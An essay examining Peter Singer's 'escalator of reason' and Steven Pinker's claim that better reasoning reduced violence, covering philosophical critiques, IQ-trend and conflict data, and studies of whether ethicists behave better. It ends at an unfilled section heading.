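# The escalator of reason: does better reasoning lead to better morals?

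## Why did Singer think reasoning leads to impartial morality?

The escalator of reason is a metaphor for what can happen when people argue about how to treat one another. Someone who starts to reason may reach conclusions they did not choose and could not foresee, much as a person who steps onto an escalator ends up wherever it goes. In *The Expanding Circle*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1981) used the image to argue that moral reasoning tends towards impartiality, which means giving equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them. The circle is the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Singer opened the book with a passage in which the historian W. E. H. Lecky described the circle widening from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals.

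The psychologist Steven Pinker later made the escalator one of five historical forces behind a long decline in violence, as The New Atlantis' *Swords into Syllogisms* lists them, and some people now ask whether reasoning would also lead a very intelligent machine to impartial morality. Singer's original claim was about where reasoning leads, not about history or machines, and it needs its own defence.

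Singer wrote the book as an answer to sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour, which the Harvard zoologist Edward O. Wilson named in 1975. Wilson had suggested that it might be time to take ethics away from philosophers and hand it to scientists. The field's central puzzle was altruism, meaning behaviour that benefits others but leaves the altruist somewhat worse off. A blackbird that calls out when a hawk passes overhead warns the flock but gives away its own position, so natural selection ought to weed out the genes for calling.

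Sociobiologists had two main explanations for altruism. Kin altruism is help for relatives, who carry many of the same genes. A parent and child share half their genes, an aunt and niece a quarter, and first cousins an eighth. Risking one's life to remove a similar risk from two children or eight cousins therefore doesn't reduce, on average, how many copies of one's genes survive. Reciprocal altruism is help for those who return it. In Singer's illustration, a swimmer runs a 5% risk of drowning to rescue a stranger who would otherwise face a 50% risk. If the stranger later does the same for the swimmer, each has swapped one large risk for two small ones. Helping others in this way is an advantage only where enough individuals remember cheats and refuse to help them.

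Neither kinship nor reciprocity explains why people give to strangers who can never repay them. Singer often cited blood donation in Britain, where more than a million people a year gave blood without payment and never learned who received it. When Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had first given, fewer than 2% gave an answer that suggested self-interest. Singer argued that reasoning had extended to strangers impulses that began with kin and allies.

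### A quarrel over nuts

Singer observed that when he types, the words he expects appear on the page, but when he starts to reason, he can't predict where he will end up. He wrote that beginning to reason is "like stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight". His best-known example is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who supposedly came across Euclid's *Elements* lying open in a private library at the 47th theorem. Hobbes swore that the theorem was impossible. He read the proof, which relied on an earlier theorem, then read the proof of that one, and so on back until he had to accept the conclusion, because it followed from axioms he could not reject.

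Singer suggested that ethics might have developed as mathematics did, from practical beginnings. Counting must have helped early humans to survive, and the people who cut notches in sticks did not know they had started towards prime numbers and the differential calculus. Ethics might similarly have grown out of the practical needs of living in groups. Singer admitted that this was partly speculation, since "ideas leave no fossils". The parallel is also looser than the comparison implies. He conceded in his preface that 2,500 years of moral philosophy have not produced generally accepted results about the nature of ethics, and Hobbes found Euclid's method much harder to apply to politics.

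A quarrel over food, extended here from Singer's sketch, illustrates the argument. A woman in an early human band takes nuts that others have gathered, but objects when anyone takes hers. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining itself, but humans have language, so the others can ask her why she may take their nuts when they may not take hers. She wants the band on her side, so she needs a reason that the rest of the band could accept. "Because it benefits me" fails because every one of them could say the same.

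So she argues instead that she is a great warrior, and that warriors should have a bigger share. This reason is at least impartial in form, because it entitles any equally good warrior to as many nuts, and she will lose some of her own when she grows old and slow. She may be thoroughly cynical, but that doesn't matter much for Singer's purposes, because she has now put forward a general rule that other people can examine.

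Singer thought that for most of history people mostly followed custom, until someone like Socrates asked what the custom was for. Suppose a woman says that warriors should eat more, and someone asks her why. She might reply that well-fed warriors keep everybody safe. Her rule then rests on the interests of the whole band, and it should be dropped if the warriors would fight just as well on ordinary rations while the children go hungry. Or she might reply that warriors simply deserve more, whatever the consequences. Singer argues that if she is expressing a preference, it must be weighed with everyone else's and gets no extra weight for sounding moral. If she is reporting a moral truth that holds whatever anyone wants, she has to explain what such a truth could be and how she came to know it. In 1981 Singer, following the Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie, thought that nobody had such an explanation.

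This reasoning leaves only one principle, the equal consideration of interests. To apply it, the band should imagine living the lives of everyone the decision affects, one after another, and choose the outcome they would prefer across all those lives.

The final step applies the same rule to people outside the band. Suppose a hungry group from the next valley arrives, and the band proposes to drive it away from the nuts. Within the band, nobody can justify a bigger share just by saying that it is "mine". If the members now treat "ours" as a complete justification, they are relying on the same bare appeal to whose interest is at stake that they reject among themselves. Singer argued that reasoning beings will not accept that conflict in their beliefs "insofar as they do reason". The same step extends moral concern from tribe to nation, from nation to humanity, and then to every animal that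 can feel pleasure or pain. He expected the expansion to end there, since nothing anyone does can matter to a thing that feels nothing.

Singer argued that once people have a habit of reasoning, its logic carries them beyond the need that produced it. People began giving reasons because they had to persuade other members of their group, and Singer recognised that public justification might therefore be expected to favour the group over outsiders, whom no one had to persuade. As an example of reasoning going further, he pointed to the old European laws that barred foreigners from inheriting property. France's revolutionary assembly abolished its version in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that gave French citizens the same right, and France dropped that restriction in 1819.

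A single case like that can't show that reasoning was the cause. The sociologist Edward Westermarck had attributed the same widening to growing communities and spreading sympathy, and Singer accepted both explanations. He put more weight on the fact that Confucius, Rabbi Hillel, the *Mahabharata* and the Roman Stoics all arrived at something close to the golden rule.

### What he conceded to human nature

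Singer's conclusion about equal interests was about the ethic that a group could justify collectively. He did not expect people to live by it, and he allowed that someone who consistently puts family first may be perfectly rational in the ordinary sense of pursuing what they most want.

Singer also separated what a person ought to do from what a society's moral code ought to require. William Godwin, the eighteenth-century anarchist, had imagined a fire in which one can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books bring wisdom and joy to thousands, or the archbishop's valet, who is one's father. Godwin chose the archbishop, and Singer agreed that this is right from an impartial point of view. He was more conservative about moral codes. He compared reformers who ignore evolved feelings to town planners who replaced old neighbourhoods with towers surrounded by lawns that people didn't use. A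 workable code will rely on parental love, because children get better care from their parents than from strangers. It will forbid killing rather than require people to preserve life, as strict impartiality would, because most people can obey the first rule and hardly anyone can obey the second. Singer justified this partial code on the grounds that it serves everybody's interests.

### King Henry and Peasant Peter

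The philosopher Gary Gutting (2011) criticized Pinker's version of the argument, which relies more on logic than Singer's does. Pinker had written that anyone who says "It's bad for you to hurt me" is committed to "It's bad for me to hurt you", because logic does not distinguish between "me" and "you". Gutting imagined a King Henry who claims that his superior rank gives him a right to harm Peasant Peter, while Peter has no right to harm him. Henry adds that if their positions were reversed, Peter would have the right and he would not. Henry does not contradict himself. Gutting concluded that showing Henry is wrong requires a further premise, that all human beings are morally equal, which logic does not supply.

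The objection is sound against any argument from consistency alone. It does less damage to the book, because the warrior with her nuts is already in King Henry's position. Singer granted that her rule was impartial in form, and relied on the dilemma about preferences and mysterious truths to get from that to equality. But the objection does show how much his argument depends on that dilemma, and it also applies between groups. A band that says "every band should feed its own first, and we would accept the same treatment from you" is in Henry's position too. Its rule applies to every band in the same way, so the charge of inconsistency fails, and Singer again needs a separate reason to think the rule is wrong.

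Gutting doubted that equality was the right premise to add. If his wife and a stranger were both in a burning house, and the stranger were much easier to save, he found it hard to accept that he should not try to save his wife. Singer can partly answer this with his distinction between acts and codes, since a code that encourages such attachments may be best for everyone. But that answer will not satisfy anyone who thinks the husband acts *rightly*, and not just forgivably.

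### From moral language to moral truth

Singer's 1981 argument drew on the work of R. M. Hare, professor of moral philosophy at Oxford. Hare held that moral judgments must be universalizable, meaning that anyone who calls an act wrong must say the same of any relevantly similar act, whichever role they would occupy in it. He came to think that this feature of moral language leads to a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does most for the interests of all. Through Hare, Singer got the idea of imagining oneself in every affected life.

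A requirement that comes from moral language binds only the people who use that language. The nut-taker could stop saying "deserve" and "fair" and keep the nuts. Philosophy Now's *Peter Singer Says You Are a Bad Person* describes Singer's position as conditional in this way, with reason applying once we decide to be ethical. Singer considered this possibility, writing in his preface that people who avoid all moral language will still find themselves inwardly sorting acts into right and wrong. But that is a claim about psychology, and someone without the habit would break no rule of logic.

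In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer withdrew the argument for a different reason. It is a fact that a person's interests are one set among many, but to say they are *no more important* than anyone else's is to make a value judgment. If value judgments cannot be true, this one is just another preference and cannot settle conflicts between the others. Singer also gave a counterexample with the same structure as King Henry. A person might believe it is always wrong to push a stranger to his death, however many lives that would save, even if his own life were one of them. He claims no special importance for himself and can universalize his judgment, but he is not a utilitarian.

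Singer now thought that denying moral truth therefore led to scepticism about ethics altogether. He moved towards moral realism, also called objectivism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. He followed the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who had looked for moral axioms that a careful thinker could see to be true, like the axioms of mathematics. One of them requires each person to regard the good of any other individual as much as their own. Some critics object that such truths would be very peculiar, and Singer answered them with an argument from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit's example is the claim that anyone who knows an argument is valid and has true premises has decisive reason to accept its conclusion. Hardly anyone doubts this claim, although no experiment establishes it and it isn't true by definition. The example makes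 it plausible that there are truths about reasons, but it leaves open whether Sidgwick's axiom is one of them.

### Could evolution explain the belief in impartiality?

Sidgwick's own reasoning had not led him fully to impartiality. According to Hauskeller (2015), he found that practical reason requires us to pursue both our own best interest and the best interest of all, but gives us no way to choose between them when they conflict. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) tried to resolve this conflict with an argument from evolution.

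De Lazari-Radek and Singer drew on the work of an opponent, the philosopher Sharon Street, who had argued that natural selection shaped our values. *La réponse naturelle* (Aubé Beaudoin, 2015) briefly sets out the dilemma this creates for moral realists. If they say that evolutionary pressures have no connection with moral truth, they have no reason to trust their moral beliefs. If they say that evolution steered us towards the truth, Street thinks they are doing bad science. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accepted the first option but denied that it undermines every moral belief. Selection readily explains why people believe they should favour themselves and their kin, so the strength of that belief is no evidence that it is true. Selection does not readily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since an animal that acted on it would leave fewer descendants.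 They thought a better explanation was that humans evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and the ability then let them grasp some truths of no use to survival. Singer had argued similarly in 1981 that evolution could not remove the insight without removing the intelligence, which was too useful to lose.

Guy Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) gives what is probably the strongest reply, and it accepts the evolutionary story. The principle that everyone's good counts equally doesn't tell us what anyone's good is. For that we need a further belief, such as that suffering is bad, and no value judgment has a more obvious evolutionary explanation than that one, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. So if an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, and the impartial principle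 is left without an account of what is good for anyone. If the belief about pain can be defended despite its origin, partiality may be defensible too.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this. They replied that if evolution explains every theory of well-being, none has an advantage over the others, and one of them could still be true. Kahane compared this to cult members who discover that they think their leader is great only because they were brainwashed, and then go back to debating what makes him so great. A utilitarian could also argue that we know pain is bad from feeling it, and that nothing comparable supports partiality. That may be right, but it relies on a claim about what experience can teach us, and the evolutionary argument was supposed to settle the matter without such a claim.

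### Hume's challenge

The warrior could follow every step of the argument, agree that the hungry child's interests count as much as her own, and still eat the nuts. This would be unsurprising on David Hume's view. He argued in 1739 that reason can show people how to get what they want but cannot give them a new want, and he called it the "slave of the passions". The motivation gap is the difference between seeing that an act is right and being moved to do it.

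Singer agreed with Hume that reason alone produces no action. He accepted that swindlers can reason brilliantly, and that many of the 94% of Britons who did not give blood to strangers surely reasoned as well as those who did. But he argued that tools can change the purposes of the people who use them. People built cars to get to places and then discovered that they liked going for a drive. In the same way, people who begin to reason impartially because they must justify themselves to others may come to want to act on their conclusions. This desire comes from a dislike of inconsistency, which the psychologist Leon Festinger called cognitive dissonance and compared to hunger.

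The wish to avoid inconsistency is a real motive but a fairly weak one. Singer acknowledged that people can remove an inconsistency without becoming more impartial, by adopting a convenient belief or losing interest in the subject. A thorough hypocrite has no inconsistency to remove, because preaching impartiality in public and acting selfishly in private can be parts of a single plan. Singer's only replies to the hypocrite were that such a life is uncomfortable for social animals, and that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend not to find it. Neither point shows that reason requires the hypocrite to change. Whether arguments change conduct is a question for experiments.

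Singer's later realism deals with Hume differently. Following Parfit, Singer distinguished having a reason to act from being motivated to act. He imagined himself outside a dentist's office with a toothache starting, about to spend a month on a remote island. At that moment he wants only to avoid an unpleasant hour, but he still has a reason to go in. By the same logic, a person who cares nothing for distant strangers can have a reason to give to Oxfam. This protects the claim that impartial morality is rational, but it concedes that someone may see the reason clearly and not act on it. Singer asked whether that made it a Pyrrhic victory, since the poor gain nothing from reasons on which nobody acts. He still thought such truths worth having, because they would give people something to reason from besides their evolved gut reactions.

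## Did better reasoning make the world less violent?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run, and that people's growing ability to reason helped reduce it. This is a historical claim, whereas Singer's argument could be sound even if hardly anyone had ever followed it.

In his talk *A History of Violence*, Pinker (2011) estimated that violence caused about 15% of deaths in prehistoric societies without a state, compared with about 3% in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and man-made famines. He also estimated that an English person today is about fifty times less likely to be murdered than one in the Middle Ages. Deaths from lynching in the United States fell from about 150 a year to zero.

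Many of these changes took only decades, which is too fast for evolution to explain, so Pinker looked for changes in people's circumstances that favoured their peaceful side. His book names five. The state punishes aggressors, which makes attack less profitable and private revenge less necessary. Commerce makes other people worth more alive than dead. Feminization is societies' growing respect for women's interests and values. Cosmopolitanism widens sympathy by exposing people to other lives through travel, journalism and fiction. The fifth is the escalator of reason. As literacy, schooling and public debate spread, people think in more abstract and universal terms and find it harder to favour their own side. In the talk, Pinker left out feminization and called the escalator "perhaps the most profound" of the other four.

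Pinker gave reason this weight partly because he distrusted empathy and the moral sense. In *Taming the devil within us* (2011), an essay for the journal *Nature*, he called empathy fickle, because it responds to cuteness, kinship and similarity, and competition easily switches it off. He thought the moral sense was often worse, and guessed that people pursuing rough justice, religious truth or utopia had killed more than people who wanted land or loot. Reason can correct both by discrediting beliefs that excuse killing, such as the belief that Jews poison wells, and by showing people that a cycle of revenge is futile.

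Pinker accepted Hume's point that reason serves whatever the reasoner wants. He thought it would favour peace if reasoners cared about their own welfare and lived among others who could affect it and follow their reasoning. To get from these conditions to non-violence, he relied on the argument about "me" and "you" that Gutting's King Henry resists. Pinker and Tupy (2025), in *The Golden Age of Humanity?*, derive morality from self-interest, sociality and impartiality. That makes impartiality look more like a premise than a conclusion, although they still hold that nobody can coherently demand well-being for himself alone.

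The timing of some reforms also seemed to favour ideas over wealth as the cause. In the eighteenth century one European government after another abolished judicial torture, and England cut its list of capital crimes from 222, which included robbing a rabbit warren, to four by 1861. English incomes hardly grew until the nineteenth century, but printing had become 25 times more efficient by 1700, and most Englishmen could soon read. This is decent evidence against wealth as the cause, but it doesn't show whether reason or cosmopolitanism was responsible, since the same presses printed both philosophical pamphlets and novels.

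### White bears and camels

For the twentieth century, Pinker had something closer to a measurement of reasoning. In the early 1980s the philosopher James Flynn noticed that the publishers of IQ tests kept resetting the scores to hold the average at 100, because each generation was answering more of the same questions correctly. Flynn collected results from around the world and found a rise of about three points a decade.

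At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise about 30 points in the century after 1910, or two standard deviations of 15 points each. An average person today would score about 130 by the norms of 1910, higher than roughly 98% of the people alive then. An average person from 1910 would score about 70 by today's norms, around the usual threshold for intellectual disability.

Half the population of 1910 was obviously not intellectually disabled, and the subtest scores suggest what changed. In his Reason essay *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, the science writer Michael Shermer says that people improved only slightly at vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, and that almost all the gains came in two subtests, similarities and matrices. In the similarities subtest, test-takers say what two things have in common. For a dog and a rabbit, "both are mammals" earns more credit than "you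 use dogs to hunt rabbits". In the matrices subtest, they work out the pattern in a set of abstract figures and supply the missing piece.

Flynn thought that people had learned to look at the world through "scientific spectacles". He often cited the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with illiterate Russian peasants. Luria asked them to suppose that bears are white wherever there is always snow, then asked what colour bears would be at the North Pole. They answered that they had only seen brown bears. When he told them that there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a certain German town had any, some thought it might, if it was big enough. They could reason about things they knew, but they would not take a hypothetical seriously. Modern schools and jobs require people to reason about hypotheticals. By Flynn's count, the share of Americans in cognitively demanding professions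 rose from 3% in 1900 to 35% in 2000.

The hypothesis of a moral Flynn effect adds that longer schooling and scientific habits of thought make people better at abstract reasoning, which helps them detach themselves from their own position and consider how things look from someone else's. Violence that made sense only from their own position then loses its justification. A man who won't discuss imaginary bears is also unlikely to consider how he would see a conflict if he had been born on the other side of the border. Pinker thought this effect helped to explain the absence of war between great powers after 1945, the decline in conflict after the Cold War, and the campaigns for the rights of minorities, women, children, gay people and animals. He introduced the hypothesis cautiously, writing that "the idea is not crazy". Shermer was more confident that it was true.

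Pinker illustrated the change with the bigotry of eminent men. Theodore Roosevelt wrote that he would not go so far as to say the only good Indians were dead ones, but he believed it of nine out of ten. The young Winston Churchill called the people of India "a beastly people with a beastly religion". These examples give the hypothesis less support than they seem to, because Roosevelt was a prolific author and Churchill later won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and neither would probably have struggled with a similarities test. Pinker explained that they never made the mental leap of treating other races with the consideration they gave their own, whereas adults now guide children through it. If so, moral views may have improved because children are taught differently, not because they reason better.

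### What the studies can show

Pinker's *Nature* essay cited studies of individuals and of whole countries. In one study of individuals, Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) gave cognitive tests to about 1,000 trainee truck drivers, who also played a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player gains by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. Trainees with higher scores predicted others' choices better. When they moved second, their response also depended more on what the first player had done. This is skilful reciprocity, which Singer saw as the starting point of ethics. It gives a player no reason to help someone who can't return the favour.

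Ian Deary and colleagues (2008) followed 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were more likely at thirty to be anti-racist, socially liberal and in favour of working women. The attitudes can't have caused the test scores, because the tests came twenty years earlier. Still, clever children may just be quicker to pick up whatever opinions educated people hold. In Britain in 2000 those opinions were liberal, but in 1910 they often included eugenics. A more technical problem seems to me more serious for Pinker's argument. Deary measured general intelligence, the factor common to all mental tests, but Pinker himself wrote that the historical rise in test scores was not a rise in general intelligence.

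It is similarly hard to establish cause from the national studies. Heiner Rindermann (2008) compared countries' average results on intelligence and school tests from 1960 to 1972 with their politics from 1991 to 2003. Reason reports that higher scores predicted more democracy and a stronger rule of law, even among countries that started out equally prosperous. The scores came first here too, but well-schooled countries differ from others in many ways besides how well their citizens reason. For example, several in eastern Europe became democracies in this period after the Soviet Union collapsed.

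Clayton Thyne (2006) studied civil wars in about 160 countries between 1980 and 1999. He compared countries one standard deviation above the average in primary school enrolment with countries one standard deviation below it. The first group was 73% less likely to have a civil war the following year, after he allowed for income, population, ethnic divisions and other factors. This is the only one of the four studies with violence as its outcome. But Thyne's explanation was partly that a government shows people it cares about them by paying for schools, which gives them less reason to rebel. That could happen even if the children learned nothing about abstract reasoning.

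None of the four compares one generation with the next, which is what the moral Flynn effect is about. Shermer also cited a 2013 experiment in which people assigned to read literary fiction became better at judging others' emotions. He thought it settled the direction of cause, but several larger attempts to repeat it found no effect.

### Why did it take so long?

In Big Think's *Steven Pinker on Reason and the Decline of Violence*, the writer Will Wilkinson accepted that violence had fallen but thought Pinker had not explained where the reasoning came from. Wilkinson attributed to Pinker, an evolutionary psychologist, the view that the mind is a collection of specialized parts that evolved for particular tasks, none of which was impartial reasoning. If so, Pinker still had to explain how people came to reason impartially and why they had not done so tens of thousands of years ago.

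Pinker's book has a partial answer. Anyone who can understand "This is the cat that killed the rat" can also understand "This is the rat that ate the malt", because the mind combines ideas according to general rules. In the same way, people who reason with one another will "sooner or later" discover the benefits of non-violence. Pinker added that literacy, cities and long-distance travel had to come first. Wilkinson replied that the explanation depends entirely on these conditions. The general rules show that people *could* reason their way to peace, but everyone already knew that. Pinker treats the arrival of literacy and cities as given, when that is what needs explaining.

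In another reply from the book, quoted in The New Atlantis, Pinker suggested that we may not need a special explanation of why free and rational people came to oppose slavery and despotism, just as we don't need one for why biologists discovered that DNA has four bases. It does have four, and competent biologists were bound to find out. The comparison works only if there are moral facts to discover, as Singer came to believe. It also doesn't explain why the discovery happened when it did.

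Wilkinson's most damaging suggestion is that better reasoning and gentler morals might have a common cause. He thought the rules of good reasoning were a cultural achievement that people learn from one another, as they learn manners. If people learned both abstract thinking and an aversion to cruelty from schools and city life, the two would increase together even if neither affected the other.

### Two world wars and a crime wave

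Test scores were already rising when Europe's best-educated nations fought the two world wars. In response, Pinker pointed out that the Second World War killed more people than any other event in history, but only just makes the top ten after adjusting for world population. He regarded the ideologies behind the wars as throwbacks, and the first half of the century as a peak in violence that was followed by a decline. Flynn's account also supports Pinker a little, because Flynn thought the gains took on a new pattern after 1950, with very large improvements in solving unfamiliar problems.

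Violent crime rose sharply in many Western countries from the 1960s, but if the gains in abstract reasoning were largest after 1950, the generation that grew up with them should have been unusually peaceful. In *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker lists the crime boom of the 1960s to 1980s among the reversals that his graphs plainly show, and in *Better Angels* he treated it as a temporary failure of the civilizing process. That could be true, since any of the five forces at work could temporarily increase violence. But for the same reason, the rough match between rising scores and falling violence is weak evidence that one caused the other.

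The long peace between great powers may also be partly luck. Very large wars are rare enough that long gaps between them are normal. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly differed from the earlier pattern.

The peace also has other explanations. Pinker credited much of it to democracy, trade and international organizations, each of which predicted peace in the statistical work of Bruce Russett and John Oneal. He credited the state with most of the fall in homicide after the Middle Ages, which came long before IQ tests existed. His argument against wealth as an explanation works for the eighteenth century, when incomes were flat, but after 1945 incomes and test scores rose together. Nuclear weapons may also have kept the peace by giving leaders a self-interested reason to avoid war, which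 requires no impartial concern for foreigners. Pinker doubted this because poison gas had not prevented earlier wars. Truthdig's *The ‘Long Peace’ Is Not Upon Us* objects that nuclear bombs are incomparably more destructive, which seems right.

Pinker can answer that reason works through the other forces, since people had to think of democracy and the United Nations before they could build them. That is plausible, but it makes reason's contribution very hard to measure separately.

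### The historians' reply

Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale edited the most extensive response from historians, *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2022). Guédon, an anthropologist who sides with the critics, describes the book's arguments chapter by chapter in a review also titled *The Darker Angels of our Nature*. Many of the arguments concern whether violence fell at all. Linda Fibiger, who studies ancient human remains, argues that the prehistoric skeletons Pinker relies on are an unrepresentative sample. Dag Lindström points out that most of the evidence for a long decline in homicide comes from western and northern Europe, and that Pinker extended the pattern to the rest of the world.

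These criticisms of the numbers are fair, but they weaken the case for the escalator only to a limited extent, because Pinker attributed the drop from prehistoric levels to the rise of states, not to reasoning. *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, an essay by a researcher who has published on the subject, suggests that violence was low or moderate in deep prehistory, rose when people settled in larger and more complex societies, and fell again under states and modern institutions. If so, Pinker was wrong about prehistory but right that violence fell later, in the period when reasoning is supposed to have mattered.

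Daniel Lord Smail objects that Pinker mostly counted killings, which leaves out slavery, imprisonment, domestic abuse and much else. This is only partly fair. *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* includes assault, rape, corporal punishment and deliberate famine in Pinker's definition of violence, and the book covers torture and slavery. For those two, however, Pinker's talk counted the countries that had passed laws against them, which doesn't measure how many people still suffer.

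Eric Weitz's criticism bears most directly on reason. He points out that the Enlightenment thinkers who argued for liberty also sorted humanity into races, ranked them, and treated some people as incapable of rational thought. Shermer had suggested that the skill of classing dogs and rabbits as mammals also helps us to class black and white people as human. Weitz's examples show that people can use the same skill to divide humanity. Pinker replied that racism and conquest are as old as civilization, that eighteenth-century thinkers were the first to challenge the whole idea of empire, and that later racial doctrines owed much to a reaction against the Enlightenment. This is a reasonable defence of the period, but it leaves open whether abstract thinking by itself leads people to favour the wider category of humanity over narrower ones such as race.

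Weitz also complains that Pinker "soars over the hard political struggle" by which slaves, women and others won their rights. We would need to look at the history of abolition to judge how much arguments contributed to those struggles.

### Falling scores and rising wars

Since Pinker wrote, both trends he connected have faltered. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the test scores of Norwegian military conscripts rose up to those born in the mid-1970s, then fell among men born later. The fall also appeared between older and younger brothers, so a change in which families were having children can't explain it. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) looked at almost 400,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for matrix reasoning, one of the skills that had risen most, but rose for mentally rotating shapes. Pinker had already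 acknowledged in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the rise was petering out in some of the countries where it had gone on longest.

War has increased much more sharply. *The decline of war and violence* (Goldstein and Pinker, 2016) reported that the global death rate from war fell from 22 per 100,000 people in 1945 to 0.3 in 2011, before the war in Syria pushed it up. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the main international database on armed conflict, recorded 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. About 76,500 of them died in deliberate attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as in 2024.

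In *Conflict Trends*, an analysis of the same data for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Rustad (2026) reports about 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving states. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.9 per 100,000, roughly six times the rate in 2011 and less than a tenth of the rate in 1945. Rustad adds that more people died in such battles in the past five years than in the twenty years before 2021.

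Pinker has not disputed the change. He told the *Financial Times* that the invasion of Ukraine "changed the data" and that he had underestimated the appeal of conquest to political leaders (Mance, 2022, *Steven Pinker*). He thought the forces that had reduced war were still operating but had been too weak to deter Vladimir Putin. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum that recent wars had "wiped out about 30 years of progress", though death rates were still lower than between the 1950s and the 1980s. He had always said the decline might not continue, so the new figures don't refute him.

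It is also unlikely that slightly lower scores on matrix tests caused these wars. A few leaders can start a war however well the average citizen reasons, so war is poor evidence for or against the moral Flynn effect. Everyday violence would be better evidence, and there is far more of it. CISAC's *Worse than War* (2026), a Stanford research centre's summary of a book by Anke Hoeffler and James Fearon, says that homicide, violence between partners and severe physical punishment of children do much more harm than wars and terrorism. Pinker said in 2025 that homicide had fallen over the previous couple of decades, when test scores were dropping in Norway and on parts of the American test. A proper comparison would need to track scores and violence country by country, because the worldwide homicide figure also covers places where schooling is still expanding quickly.

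## Do moral arguments change what people do?

National trends in test scores and violence can't show whether an argument changed anyone's conduct, but psychologists have looked for that effect in individuals. The best-known sceptic is Jonathan Haidt. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that people reach most moral judgments through quick feelings and then look for reasons to support them. He compared moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client, whereas many philosophers had compared it to a judge seeking the truth.

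### Julie and Mark

Haidt relied partly on interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy conducted in 2000 with 30 students at the University of Virginia. The students heard about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students thought this was acceptable. The interviewer challenged the others' reasons, mentioning the contraception if they worried about birth defects and pointing out that there was no emotional harm if they worried about that. Most students gave up the reason but kept the judgment, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. Some said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

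This looks like evidence against Singer's view. The woman who took the nuts was supposed to change her rule when her reasons failed, but these students kept their rules even after they ran out of reasons.

Later experiments found more evidence that reasoning affects moral judgment. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many people don't believe that Julie and Mark came to no harm. Someone who thinks the pair took a foolish risk has a reason to condemn them, even if the interviewer won't accept it. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument for tolerating what the siblings did. The argument's strength made no difference to people who answered at once, but those who had to wait two minutes were more tolerant after the strong argument than after the weak one.

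Haidt thought that people seldom argue themselves out of a feeling, but that other people's reasons can give them a new one. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) built a theory on this difference. They proposed that reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments, which would explain why people scrutinize other people's arguments more than their own. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), students had to work out which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone got it right, compared with 75% of small groups.

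The theory fits Singer's account, in which people reason because others ask them to justify themselves. But anyone can check the answer to the card puzzle once somebody explains it, and few moral questions have answers that can be checked so easily. When people who already agree discuss a moral question, they often end up with a more extreme version of the same opinion. Reasoning together probably helps most when members of the group disagree.

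### What ethics professors had for dinner

If moral reasoning improves conduct, we might expect people who do it for a living to behave a little better than their colleagues. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) brought together 17 comparisons between ethicists and other philosophers, some of which included professors from other departments. They checked voting records, sent emails that appeared to come from students, and counted the cups audiences left behind at conferences. They also asked professors about giving blood and phoning their mothers.

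The groups barely differed. Ethicists answered 62% of the emails, other philosophers 59% and professors in other fields 58%. Across all their data, Schwitzgebel and Rust counted bad conduct in 20.8% of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1% of 9,568 observations of other philosophers. The clearest difference unfavorable to ethicists came from libraries, where 8.5% of the ethics books that were off the shelf were missing or long overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books, though nobody knows who had them.

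In a 2009 survey, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the non-philosophers. In an earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust had described a possible pattern of "motivationally ineffectual discovery", in which reflection reveals moral truths but doesn't change behaviour. The answers about meat show this motivation gap. Schwitzgebel and Rust also considered whether ethicists use their skills to excuse what they already do, as Haidt's lawyer would. The answers fit that explanation badly, because ethicists looking for an excuse would be unlikely to call eating meat wrong so often.

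*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presented the findings as a challenge to the faith in reasoning that Haidt had called a delusion. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries gave much the same result, except that ethicists there were more likely to be vegetarian. But these people chose to become ethicists. If ethics attracts people who find it unusually hard to behave well, studying it could be improving their behavior without making it better than average.

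### A class on meat

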